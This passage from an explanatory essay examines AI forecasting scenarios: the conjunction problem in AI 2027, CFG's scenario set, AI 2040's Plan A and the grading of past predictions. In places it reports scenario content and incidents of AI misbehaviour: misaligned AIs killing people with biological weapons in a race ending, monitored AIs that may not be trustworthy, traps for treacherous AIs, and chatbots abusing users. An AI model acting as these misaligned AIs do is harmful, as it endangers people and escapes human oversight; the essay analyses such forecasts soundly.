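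Another reader, commenting on the group's blog, accepted much of the scenario but pointed out that it omitted a government takeover of the AI companies, which the American government might attempt because it has both the legal powers and the political motives.

Concrete detail helps less when people reject a premise of the whole scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful, as finding the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. More detail about chip inspections won't settle a disagreement about how powerful superintelligence would be.

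The third benefit of a concrete story is that people can check its claims. *AI 2027* has dates throughout and displays numerical forecasts beside the text. Its authors also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo argued on the AI Futures Project's blog for testing policy proposals in a similarly concrete way.

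### The conjunction problem

Every added detail also makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 85% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 20 such steps, it is about 4%.

Readers often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more events, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment, they asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its version required an extra event. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a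 reason for it. Lifland told AXRP that AI risk feels more pressing or real to readers in a scenario than in an abstract argument. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but it also means that readers shouldn't treat how convinced they feel as evidence.

Lifland agreed with AXRP's host that the team was mainly claiming to have the rough shape of the trajectory right. If that shape covers only the timing, the AIs' misalignment and the government's involvement, and each is independent and 85% likely to be right, there is a 61% chance that all three are right, compared with 20% for ten such points. Many different stories have the same shape, so the shape can be likely even if each story is very unlikely.

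This is a good defence of details that don't affect the outcome. In the race ending, the AI kills people with biological weapons, but Lifland thinks the result is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. A different weapon would hardly change the forecast. The defence doesn't cover the committee's 6–4 vote, because that vote decides whether humanity survives in the story. The theft of Agent-2 is an intermediate case, since China might catch up in other ways. Authors could prevent later arguments by marking, before publication, which steps the outcome depends on.

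Another reply is that the steps aren't independent. Suppose there's an 80% chance that AI can take over AI research as quickly as the authors expect, and most of the steps depend on this. If it can, each step has a 97% chance of happening, and if it can't, 37%. Each step still has an 85% chance overall (0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 37%), but the chance that all ten happen is now about 59% (0.8 × 0.97¹⁰, plus a negligible amount from the other case).

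The technical steps in *AI 2027* are plausibly correlated in this way. If AI automates coding early, faster research and rising revenue become more likely. But correlation also raises the chance that many steps fail together. In the example, the chance that half or fewer of the steps happen rises from 1% to about 18%, because one wrong assumption can prevent most of them.

Correlation doesn't raise the joint probability of steps that have separate causes, such as a spy's success and a president's temperament. Some steps also make others less likely. Fast and alarming progress makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but it also makes governments more likely to intervene before one happens. If an author gives a step an 85% chance *assuming that the earlier steps have already happened*, that figure already includes the correlation. Multiplying ten such figures gives the correct joint probability,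 about 20%, and the author can't raise it by appealing to correlation again.

### A set of exploratory scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) avoids this problem because it doesn't claim that any of its stories will happen. To build the set, CFG started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped some, such as a public backlash, because they acted mainly through other factors, and others, such as job losses, because they mostly resulted from other factors.

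CFG turned the nine factors into yes-or-no questions with fairly precise thresholds. For instance:

- Can AI agents make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Has someone released the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, so that anyone can run it?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agreed on binding limits to AI development?

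Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, for example, because it thought governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. It also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. CFG said it did this because misuse mattered more for policy, not because such futures were unlikely. The share of its scenarios that end badly therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

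The remaining combinations formed about ten groups, which became first drafts. Twenty outside experts then reviewed the work. CFG's early drafts assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some feedback suggested a long standoff between rival powers, so CFG wrote both endings. After DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive models, CFG gave the fastest scenario an ending with more developers in more countries. The review was not independent of *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts. CFG also used the *AI 2027* forecast of computing power as an upper limit for its own figures.

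CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research brings rapid progress and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In *Plateau*, AI companies run short of good data and money. In *Big AI*, a few companies sell useful agents that still need supervision. The others are *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*.

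CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility instead of ranking them. It did include other numbers, such as yearly growth in the largest training run, which starts at 2.5-fold in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*. It also estimated scores on RE-Bench, the AI research benchmark from the April 2025 timelines model. CFG calls these scores "demonstrative only", but they still help show the range the scenarios cover. In *Take-off*, CFG's fastest scenario, the score for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same as the median forecast on Metaculus.

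Readers can check the dated claims within each scenario. In *Plateau*, coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026, which is roughly what happened. The scenario also has progress flattening by late 2026, whereas METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Plateau* is therefore a poor description of 2026, but CFG never said how likely it was, so the mismatch isn't a forecasting error, and CFG can't get credit for having favoured the right scenario either.

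Sarma and colleagues don't think a probability alone is much use to policymakers either. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how different decisions would change the forecast.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040* answers one such question at length: what would happen if the American government made good decisions about AI? The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on it. It appeared on 9 July 2026 and runs to 90 pages as a PDF, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Dean led the work on verification, computing power and economics, and Halstead led the modelling of secret AI projects.

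Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario assumes America acts wisely, as its writers hope it will, and forecasts how everyone else would realistically behave, including any attempts to thwart American plans. The story starts on a path similar to that of *AI 2027* and runs year by year to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

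AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the new administration proposes a deal to China. China accepts because it also worries about losing control of AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for about 98.5% of chips.

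The missing 1.5% partly determines the schedule. A country that hid that many chips could train dangerous AI in secret, but the team calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. They conclude that a slowdown can't safely last much longer than that. A long pause has other risks. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, and as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it. The estimate of a secret project's speed is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the model behind it a best guess and reports that team members had different intuitions about it.

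From the early 2030s, the two countries jointly raise the permitted level of AI. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as top human experts, and put billions of copies to work on making more advanced AI safe. The copies work in guarded data centres, where people and other AIs watch them in case they can't be trusted. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs a final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs build superintelligence only after they have been given this authority.

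Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to buy time, and the second is to make AI research public so that outsiders can check it. The third is to spread the technology widely enough that no company or country has a monopoly. The fourth is to make sure countries can undo the build-up, because a renewed race would go even faster if the deal broke down with far more chips in the world. The plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal.

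Even during this slowdown, world output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A citizens' dividend supports everyone else, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. Mowshowitz considers the economic projections too optimistic, though he thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth.

The mixture of wish and forecast confuses readers. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, called the result an optimistic forecast and found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. The authors also sketch four other plans, including sabotaging China's AI projects and shutting down AI development. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of them acknowledged that these sketches had less detail and ambiguous endings.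 Readers therefore can't compare them with Plan A on equal terms.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said his first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and he still thought the plan was good. Mowshowitz replied to similar objections that a story without any unlikely events would be even less likely. That is true, but it defends a prediction better than a plan, because a forecaster can be roughly right if one surprise replaces another, whereas Plan A fails if the countries don't make a deal. However, people can work to make the steps of a plan more likely, which isn't true of most steps in a forecast.

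The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

The authors expected no deal, so the absence of one will hardly count against their judgement. Readers can score the scenario's years before the deal as an ordinary forecast, for example by checking whether AI dominates the 2028 election. They can also test some technical claims without a treaty. The authors think engineers could have the inspection technology ready within one to two years, and that it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. A prototype would show whether these estimates are realistic. The AI Futures Project was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September 2026, so anyone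 scoring them should specify the version.

Most of the story after 2029 depends on the deal, so if there is no deal, the scenario's predictions about China's compliance and its growth figures can't be checked against real events. Even a deal wouldn't settle whether Plan A was good advice, because nobody would see what the same countries would have done without it.

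## Scoring a scenario: how AI 2027 has been graded

*AI 2027* gives a date for almost everything it depicts, and many of those dates have passed. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded the 2025 part in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress on the numerical predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and found most of the other predictions on schedule. By August the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%. These percentages depend heavily on which predictions the graders counted and how they averaged them.

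### From a story to a score

Grading a scenario takes five steps:

1. List every claim that has a date, including claims in footnotes and charts.
2. Separate claims that contain a number, such as a test score, from claims in words.
3. Decide which source will settle each claim, ideally before its date arrives.
4. For each number, work out how fast reality moved compared with the story.
5. Average the results for the numbers, and judge the other claims one by one.

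The fourth step produces a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. If the scenario takes s months from its starting point to reach some level and real progress takes t months, the multiplier is s/t. A multiplier of 1x means real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5x means it takes twice as long.

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33x.

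Lifland has since given the team's own figure as 44%. Counting in days probably explains the difference. There are 181 days between publication on 3 April and the start of October. The scenario takes 73 days if "June" means the middle of the month and 88 if it means the end, which gives 0.40x or 0.49x. Such conventions matter most for the earliest predictions, because two weeks is a large part of a two-month interval.

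A multiplier also shows how a short delay can grow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's assessment from six months after publication, concluded that events were late "by weeks, not months". But the predictions it checked were for only a few months after publication. If something due after four months takes five, the pace is 0.8x, and at that pace the events predicted for January 2027 would happen in June. The post's author made this calculation in the comments and didn't consider a five-month delay drastic.

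### What 65% does to the takeoff

In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That period begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, reality needs 21/0.65, or 32 months, to reach the beginning and 33/0.65, or 51 months, to reach the end. The takeoff then runs from December 2027 to June 2029, which matches the authors' "late-2027 to mid-2029". The same calculation gives quite different dates for the other averages that the group has published:

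| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories, February 2026 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean over individual predictions, February 2026 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median over individual predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
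| 90% | Top of the range, August 2026 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes that reality will lag by the same proportion throughout. The authors doubted this because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. After adjusting the February figure with their AI Futures Model, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the takeoff itself is harder to justify, because its length depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. The pace measured in 2025 mostly reflects investment, chips and test scores at a time when AI contributed little to that research. In February, Kokotajlo still expected a takeoff of about one year and Lifland about two, but stretching the scenario results in 18 months for both.

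### The February grades by category

The authors counted evidence up to the end of 2025.

| Measure | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About a fifth of the predicted gain |
| 80% time horizon | Two published curves | Near one curve, below the other | 1.04x or 0.66x |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
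| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44x |
| AI software R&D uplift | Rising from an assumed 2025 level | Rising from a lower level | About 0.17x |
| Computing power | Several forecasts | Mostly as predicted | Near 1x, except perhaps the largest training run |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AIs can fix real bugs in open-source software. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also predicted too high a score: 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%.

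The time-horizon grade depends on which of the team's curves a grader uses. METR's measurements rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph the team originally shared. If the team had used its newer model in April 2025, the result would have been between the two. The first figure is fairer for judging the forecasting model, and the second for judging what readers saw.

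*AI 2027* forecast revenue more accurately than the survey's respondents did. Its forecast was about 10% too low, while the respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of two.

*AI software R&D uplift* is the speed-up in algorithmic progress due to AI. AI 2027 was written before METR published its randomised trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. The authors later lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of 2025 is now about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

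In an invented example, a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but the forecasters later learn that it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift grew by the predicted amount, but after a year it had only reached the level where the scenario began, so the pace multiplier is zero. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. That complaint is reasonable for the rate of growth, but the starting level was still wrong, and that error delays every date that depends on reaching a given level of uplift. Separate grades for level and growth would have been clearer.

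Computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had substantially exceeded the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They couldn't rule out a bigger one because companies disclose so little about training.

### Why the averages differ

The 58–66% range comes from averaging within each category and then across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, where the scenario did well, so that subject gets nearly half the weight in the direct average.

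As a simplified example, suppose the seven computing forecasts each score 1x and the other eight, two in each of four categories, each score 0.5x. The mean of all 15 forecasts is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 0.73x, while the mean of the five category averages is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6x. In the real data, a few very low scores, such as the one for uplift, probably also pull the mean below the median.

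The authors preferred the category average because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable it will make their AIs. This is a sensible reason, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering figure. But the weights are still a judgement, and using 84% instead of 65% would bring the end of the takeoff forward by 11 months.

### Predictions in words

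AI 2027's account of mid-2025 held up well. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes similar trouble for OpenAI's and Perplexity's AI browsers and for an OpenAI shopping feature that Walmart tried. Walmart had more success with a chatbot inside its own app, which about half of the app's users had tried.

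Coding agents spread much faster, as the story predicted. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The authors thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than the story suggested. They doubted another detail, that programmers gave agents many instructions through Slack or Teams.

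AI 2027's clearest miss for late 2025 was the size of the leading company's lead. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. One reader questioned whether any company was leading, since different companies were ahead at different things. The same reader pointed out that the public was getting new models within about a month, whereas the scenario suggested that a company might keep Agent-1 to itself for much longer. An author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

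The authors left another claim undecided. *AI 2027* says that AIs in late 2025 no longer misbehave as badly in public as they did in 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. xAI's Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but the Grok incident was only partly provoked.

Some correct predictions deserve little credit. The authors admit that the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Other passages are too vague to be proved wrong. For example, the story says that companies "frequently" update their models. The authors counted the faster pace of releases as support, but a reader had taken the sentence to mean daily or weekly retraining.

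Another reader asked why the authors had marked descriptions of Agent-1 as mostly correct when no real model was close to its ability. Agent-1 has an 80% time horizon of between one week and one month on the April 2025 graph, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 27 minutes. A description such as "great at helping with AI research" can fit both systems, so grading the words alone may hide a large gap in capability.

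### The August reading

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of 16 August put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The group calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%, and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

Part of the rise reflects real events. Lifland noted in the spring that company valuations had caught up with the scenario, in which the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026. But the group had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped those for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the failed one for SWE-bench, and those for computing power in late 2025, which had been mostly accurate. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public AI systems and for those that companies use internally. The February and August figures therefore don't measure the same thing, so the difference between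 them is not a measure of acceleration.

The authors said their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they felt that AI had become much more prominent. A commenter trusted the survey more than this impression, because the authors mostly meet people who care about AI. One author agreed that readers should trust the survey more unless they had seen other evidence. He also thought the group perhaps should have left the measure out, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI capabilities grow. That is a good reason to leave it out of a calculation about timelines, but the prediction still counts as a failure when grading the scenario as a whole.

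The group judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority. The authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened.

They did give themselves credit for predicting that China's best models would be about six months behind. One copy of the August post cites a gap of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and another cites seven. The authors accepted both figures as close to six, and in the four-month copy they argued that the index probably understated the gap. They hadn't said beforehand how close a figure had to be.

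The story also gives OpenBrain security strong enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached this level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The companies might do better if the test covered only theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Security matters to the story because Agent-2 is later stolen.

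### The markers for the end of 2026

In February the authors listed markers to watch for during the rest of the year. By November events had far exceeded one of them and probably exceeded another.

| Marker | In the story by the end of 2026 | Latest figure | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Over $65 billion at Anthropic in July, and reportedly near $70 billion at OpenAI in September | Ahead |
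| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion, sought by OpenAI in September | Behind |
| AI software R&D uplift | 1.9x | About 2.4x at Anthropic, inferred from METR's estimate | Probably ahead |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | Roughly 1.5 to 3 hours in spring, inferred from the 50% horizon | Probably far behind |

The revenue figures come from unnamed sources, cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). The marker has still been met unless both figures are considerably too high. If Anthropic passed $55 billion by the end of July, this took at most 16 months, compared with 21 in the scenario, so real progress was at least 1.3 times as fast.

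OpenAI's valuation has kept up with the scenario less well. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the company was seeking new funding at $1.4 trillion. The scenario's valuation reaches that level in early July 2026, assuming a smooth curve from $1 trillion in April to $2.5 trillion in December. If investors agreed to OpenAI's price by October, the rise to $1.4 trillion would have taken about 18 months, compared with 15 in the scenario, or 0.83 times the scenario's pace. The December figure is slightly unclear, since the February grading gave it as $2.5 trillion but Lifland later said that the scenario showed $3 trillion.

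The best evidence on uplift is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to algorithms improving about 2.4 times as fast. That is above the marker of 1.9 times. By this measure reality is five months ahead of the scenario, although uplift had the worst score in February.

The estimate is uncertain enough that the marker may not have been met. METR thought Anthropic's total acceleration could plausibly be as low as 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that, algorithms would be improving only about 1.5 times as fast, and the marker would not be met. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but he finds it hard to say by exactly how much.

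To meet Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", the company must be progressing twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" do so. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report. Because she relied on METR's report, her conclusion adds little independent support for the 2.4x figure.

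The time-horizon marker is the hardest to check. The table puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours at most in April. If it started at 3 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, well short of three working weeks (120 hours). Even if it doubled every two months, it would reach only about 60 hours.

This shortfall is compatible with the grade of 1.04x for 2025 because the marker comes from a superexponential curve. The horizon must double seven or eight times, or once every six to eight weeks, to go from between half an hour and an hour at the end of 2025 to 120 hours a year later. The curve was still fairly flat in 2025, so being on it then was weak evidence that AI would stay on it. The target is also far higher in the AI Futures Model, where progress at the scenario's speed leads to a horizon of about a year by the end of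 2026.

Naam tested the curve against OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AIs completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and the gap widened. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Both results could be right, either because the companies differ or because AI can speed up research considerably without completing long tasks alone.

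The authors expected this kind of ambiguity. In February they guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### What outside graders found

Outsiders have used different methods and mostly reached similar conclusions about 2025. One independent website tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents gather the evidence, and the site's owner approves each status change. In April 2026 the site listed 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind and 13 as "emerging". The other nine weren't yet testable.

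Of the 53 predictions, 27 (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the untestable predictions, and to 87% without the emerging ones as well. These percentages can't be compared with the authors' 65%, because they measure how many predictions look right, while that figure is a pace multiplier, which measures speed. A scenario in which everything happens a little late could score 0.9x on pace and still have every prediction marked "behind".

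The tracker's owner noticed that the risks seemed to be arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws on its own. The owner compares this with an ability that Agent-2 has in the scenario in early 2027, about a year later. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports a similar pattern for alignment problems. An early arrival counts as a success in a tracker, but if a danger appears without the capability that causes it in the scenario, the authors may have predicted the danger correctly but misidentified its cause.

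Even benchmark predictions can be disputed. For SWE-bench Verified, *Checking in on AI-2027* used scores from systems that make several attempts in parallel and select one. That put Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August 2025, compared with 74.5% in the authors' grading, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% a month later. A commenter objected that these systems might cost more than a person would. He also calculated that, even counting these scores, progress had been two percentage points a month instead of the predicted three.

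The post also compared a prediction about OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, with results from a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. The story has agents scoring 65% in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 62% on the revised test in late September, and a system built around GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later. But the commenter estimated that the best score on the original test was about 56%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the revised test (36%, up from 28%), while OpenAI's Operator scored lower (31%, down from 38%), so the revised test is not uniformly easier. Specifying the test version and the number of attempts in the original forecast would have prevented most of this argument.

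### Self-grading and easy predictions

Forecasters who grade themselves know best what they meant, but they have an interest in the result. The AI Futures Project has reduced this problem by publishing a spreadsheet of its predictions and verdicts. It also named its biggest error and gave low marks where it could have argued for higher ones. But it chose which predictions to drop and how to weight the rest after seeing how events turned out. An outside grader working from a list fixed at publication would have had fewer such choices to make.

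The annual State of AI Report (2026) also grades its own predictions, and its success rate depends heavily on how leniently it counts partial hits. Of ten predictions for the previous year, it graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. The report advises readers to be suspicious of partial verdicts. It never edits a prediction after publication, and it explains every grade so that readers can challenge it.

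A good grade also means little without a rival forecast. One commenter on the October assessment argued that even a committed sceptic would probably not have expected the mid-2025 predictions to be much further off. Another commenter's expectations differed seriously from the scenario only from the start of 2027, when Agent-2 nearly automates the whole process of AI research. Someone who thinks AI will keep improving at tests and coding, but won't transform research, could have made most of the same predictions for 2025, so the accuracy of those predictions is little evidence of which view is correct. Commenters wanted someone to write an equally detailed scenario with slower progress, so that graders could compare the two on the same measures.

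The numbers are also a poor measure of how fast AI changes ordinary industries. A reader who works at a metallurgical plant in Peru told the authors that AI could help prepare the plant's filings but couldn't shorten its months-long wait for permits. Revenue from AI captures some of this effect, because customers pay only for AI they expect to use, but it doesn't measure whether their businesses produce more.

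### Why the scenario has no Brier score

A pace below 1x doesn't by itself show that the authors were overconfident. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them placed the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning he gave about a four-in-five chance that reality would turn out slower.

The way people write scenarios can produce the same result. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking 12. An author who always picks the most likely duration writes a 12-month story. But each step takes 5.7 months on average, and all four take about 23. Events will therefore typically move at little more than half the story's pace, even if all those probabilities are right. Lifland said the team didn't follow this rule strictly, but the story is set in a year earlier than the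 authors' medians.

To find out whether forecasters are overconfident, graders need their probabilities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is the outcome. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident errors raise the score sharply.

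*AI 2027* tells one story and gives no probability for most of the events in it, so a grader has no pᵢ for those events. If the grader supplies the missing probabilities, the score depends on which ones the grader picks. Suppose 27 of 31 claims come true. The score is 0.13 if the grader assumes a probability of 100% for each claim, 0.11 at 85%, and 0.19 at 60%.

The claims also depend on one another. If China never combines its AI projects, later predictions about what the combined project does are closer to void than to false. If 30 claims rest on one assumption about the speed of AI progress, they are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated forecasts would.

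Graders can score the authors' separate probability distributions. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027. His Brier score for that forecast will be 0.81 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't. One such score is almost no evidence of his skill, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. To build a scorable record, a scenario's authors would have to give probabilities for dozens of its dated claims before publication and specify which claims would no longer count if an earlier one failed.

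## How earlier scenarios and forecasts turned out

Graders have had less than two years of events to compare with *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project had only nine months' worth when it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Graders have had longer to check three older works: Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024).

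### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022–2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* by working forwards one year at a time, as he later did for *AI 2027*. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly, but wrote that anyone who wanted to criticize him for this should first produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that did better.

Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, picked out and graded 35 predictions for the scenario's first three years. He spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches.

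| Year | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Score with half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

(Spicer's own bottom row has 8 partials and 6 misses, which is an addition error.)

For 2022, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would turn large language models into chatbots that people enjoyed and paid for but intellectuals considered shallow. ChatGPT came out in late November that year. He also expected programmers to build "bureaucracies", now called agent frameworks, in which one call to a model passes work to another and a third reviews the result. His example was an assistant that could follow an instruction to buy a USB stick, though he didn't expect such assistants to be very useful yet.

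In the 2023 chapter of Kokotajlo's essay, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year. Few people expected that in 2021. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, according to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview in which Kokotajlo graded the essay himself.

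The 2024 chapter was the least accurate. Kokotajlo expected excitement about AI to fade, chatbots to gain users more slowly, and new chip factories to ease the chip shortage. Spicer found that seven factories had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three looked capable of making chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo placed the chip battle between the United States and China in 2024, but the American government had already restricted exports in late 2022. A passing reference to "Harris' election" was also wrong, since Donald Trump won.

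Graders disagree about one of the 2024 predictions. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a model substantially bigger than the previous year's, and that the largest training run would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Spicer considered this one of the essay's most impressive predictions, and a reader supplied an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2, which xAI trained that year. Collier treated it as a partial miss because companies trained some bigger models. Both readings are reasonable because "substantially" has no threshold.

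In the 2025 chapter, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer, which describes that year's reasoning models and agents well. Safety researchers in the story also set traps to see whether AIs will act treacherously, get confusing results and argue about them, which happened too. But Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build agents. He thought they would train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. An AI called Cicero had already played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, three years early, but its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI.

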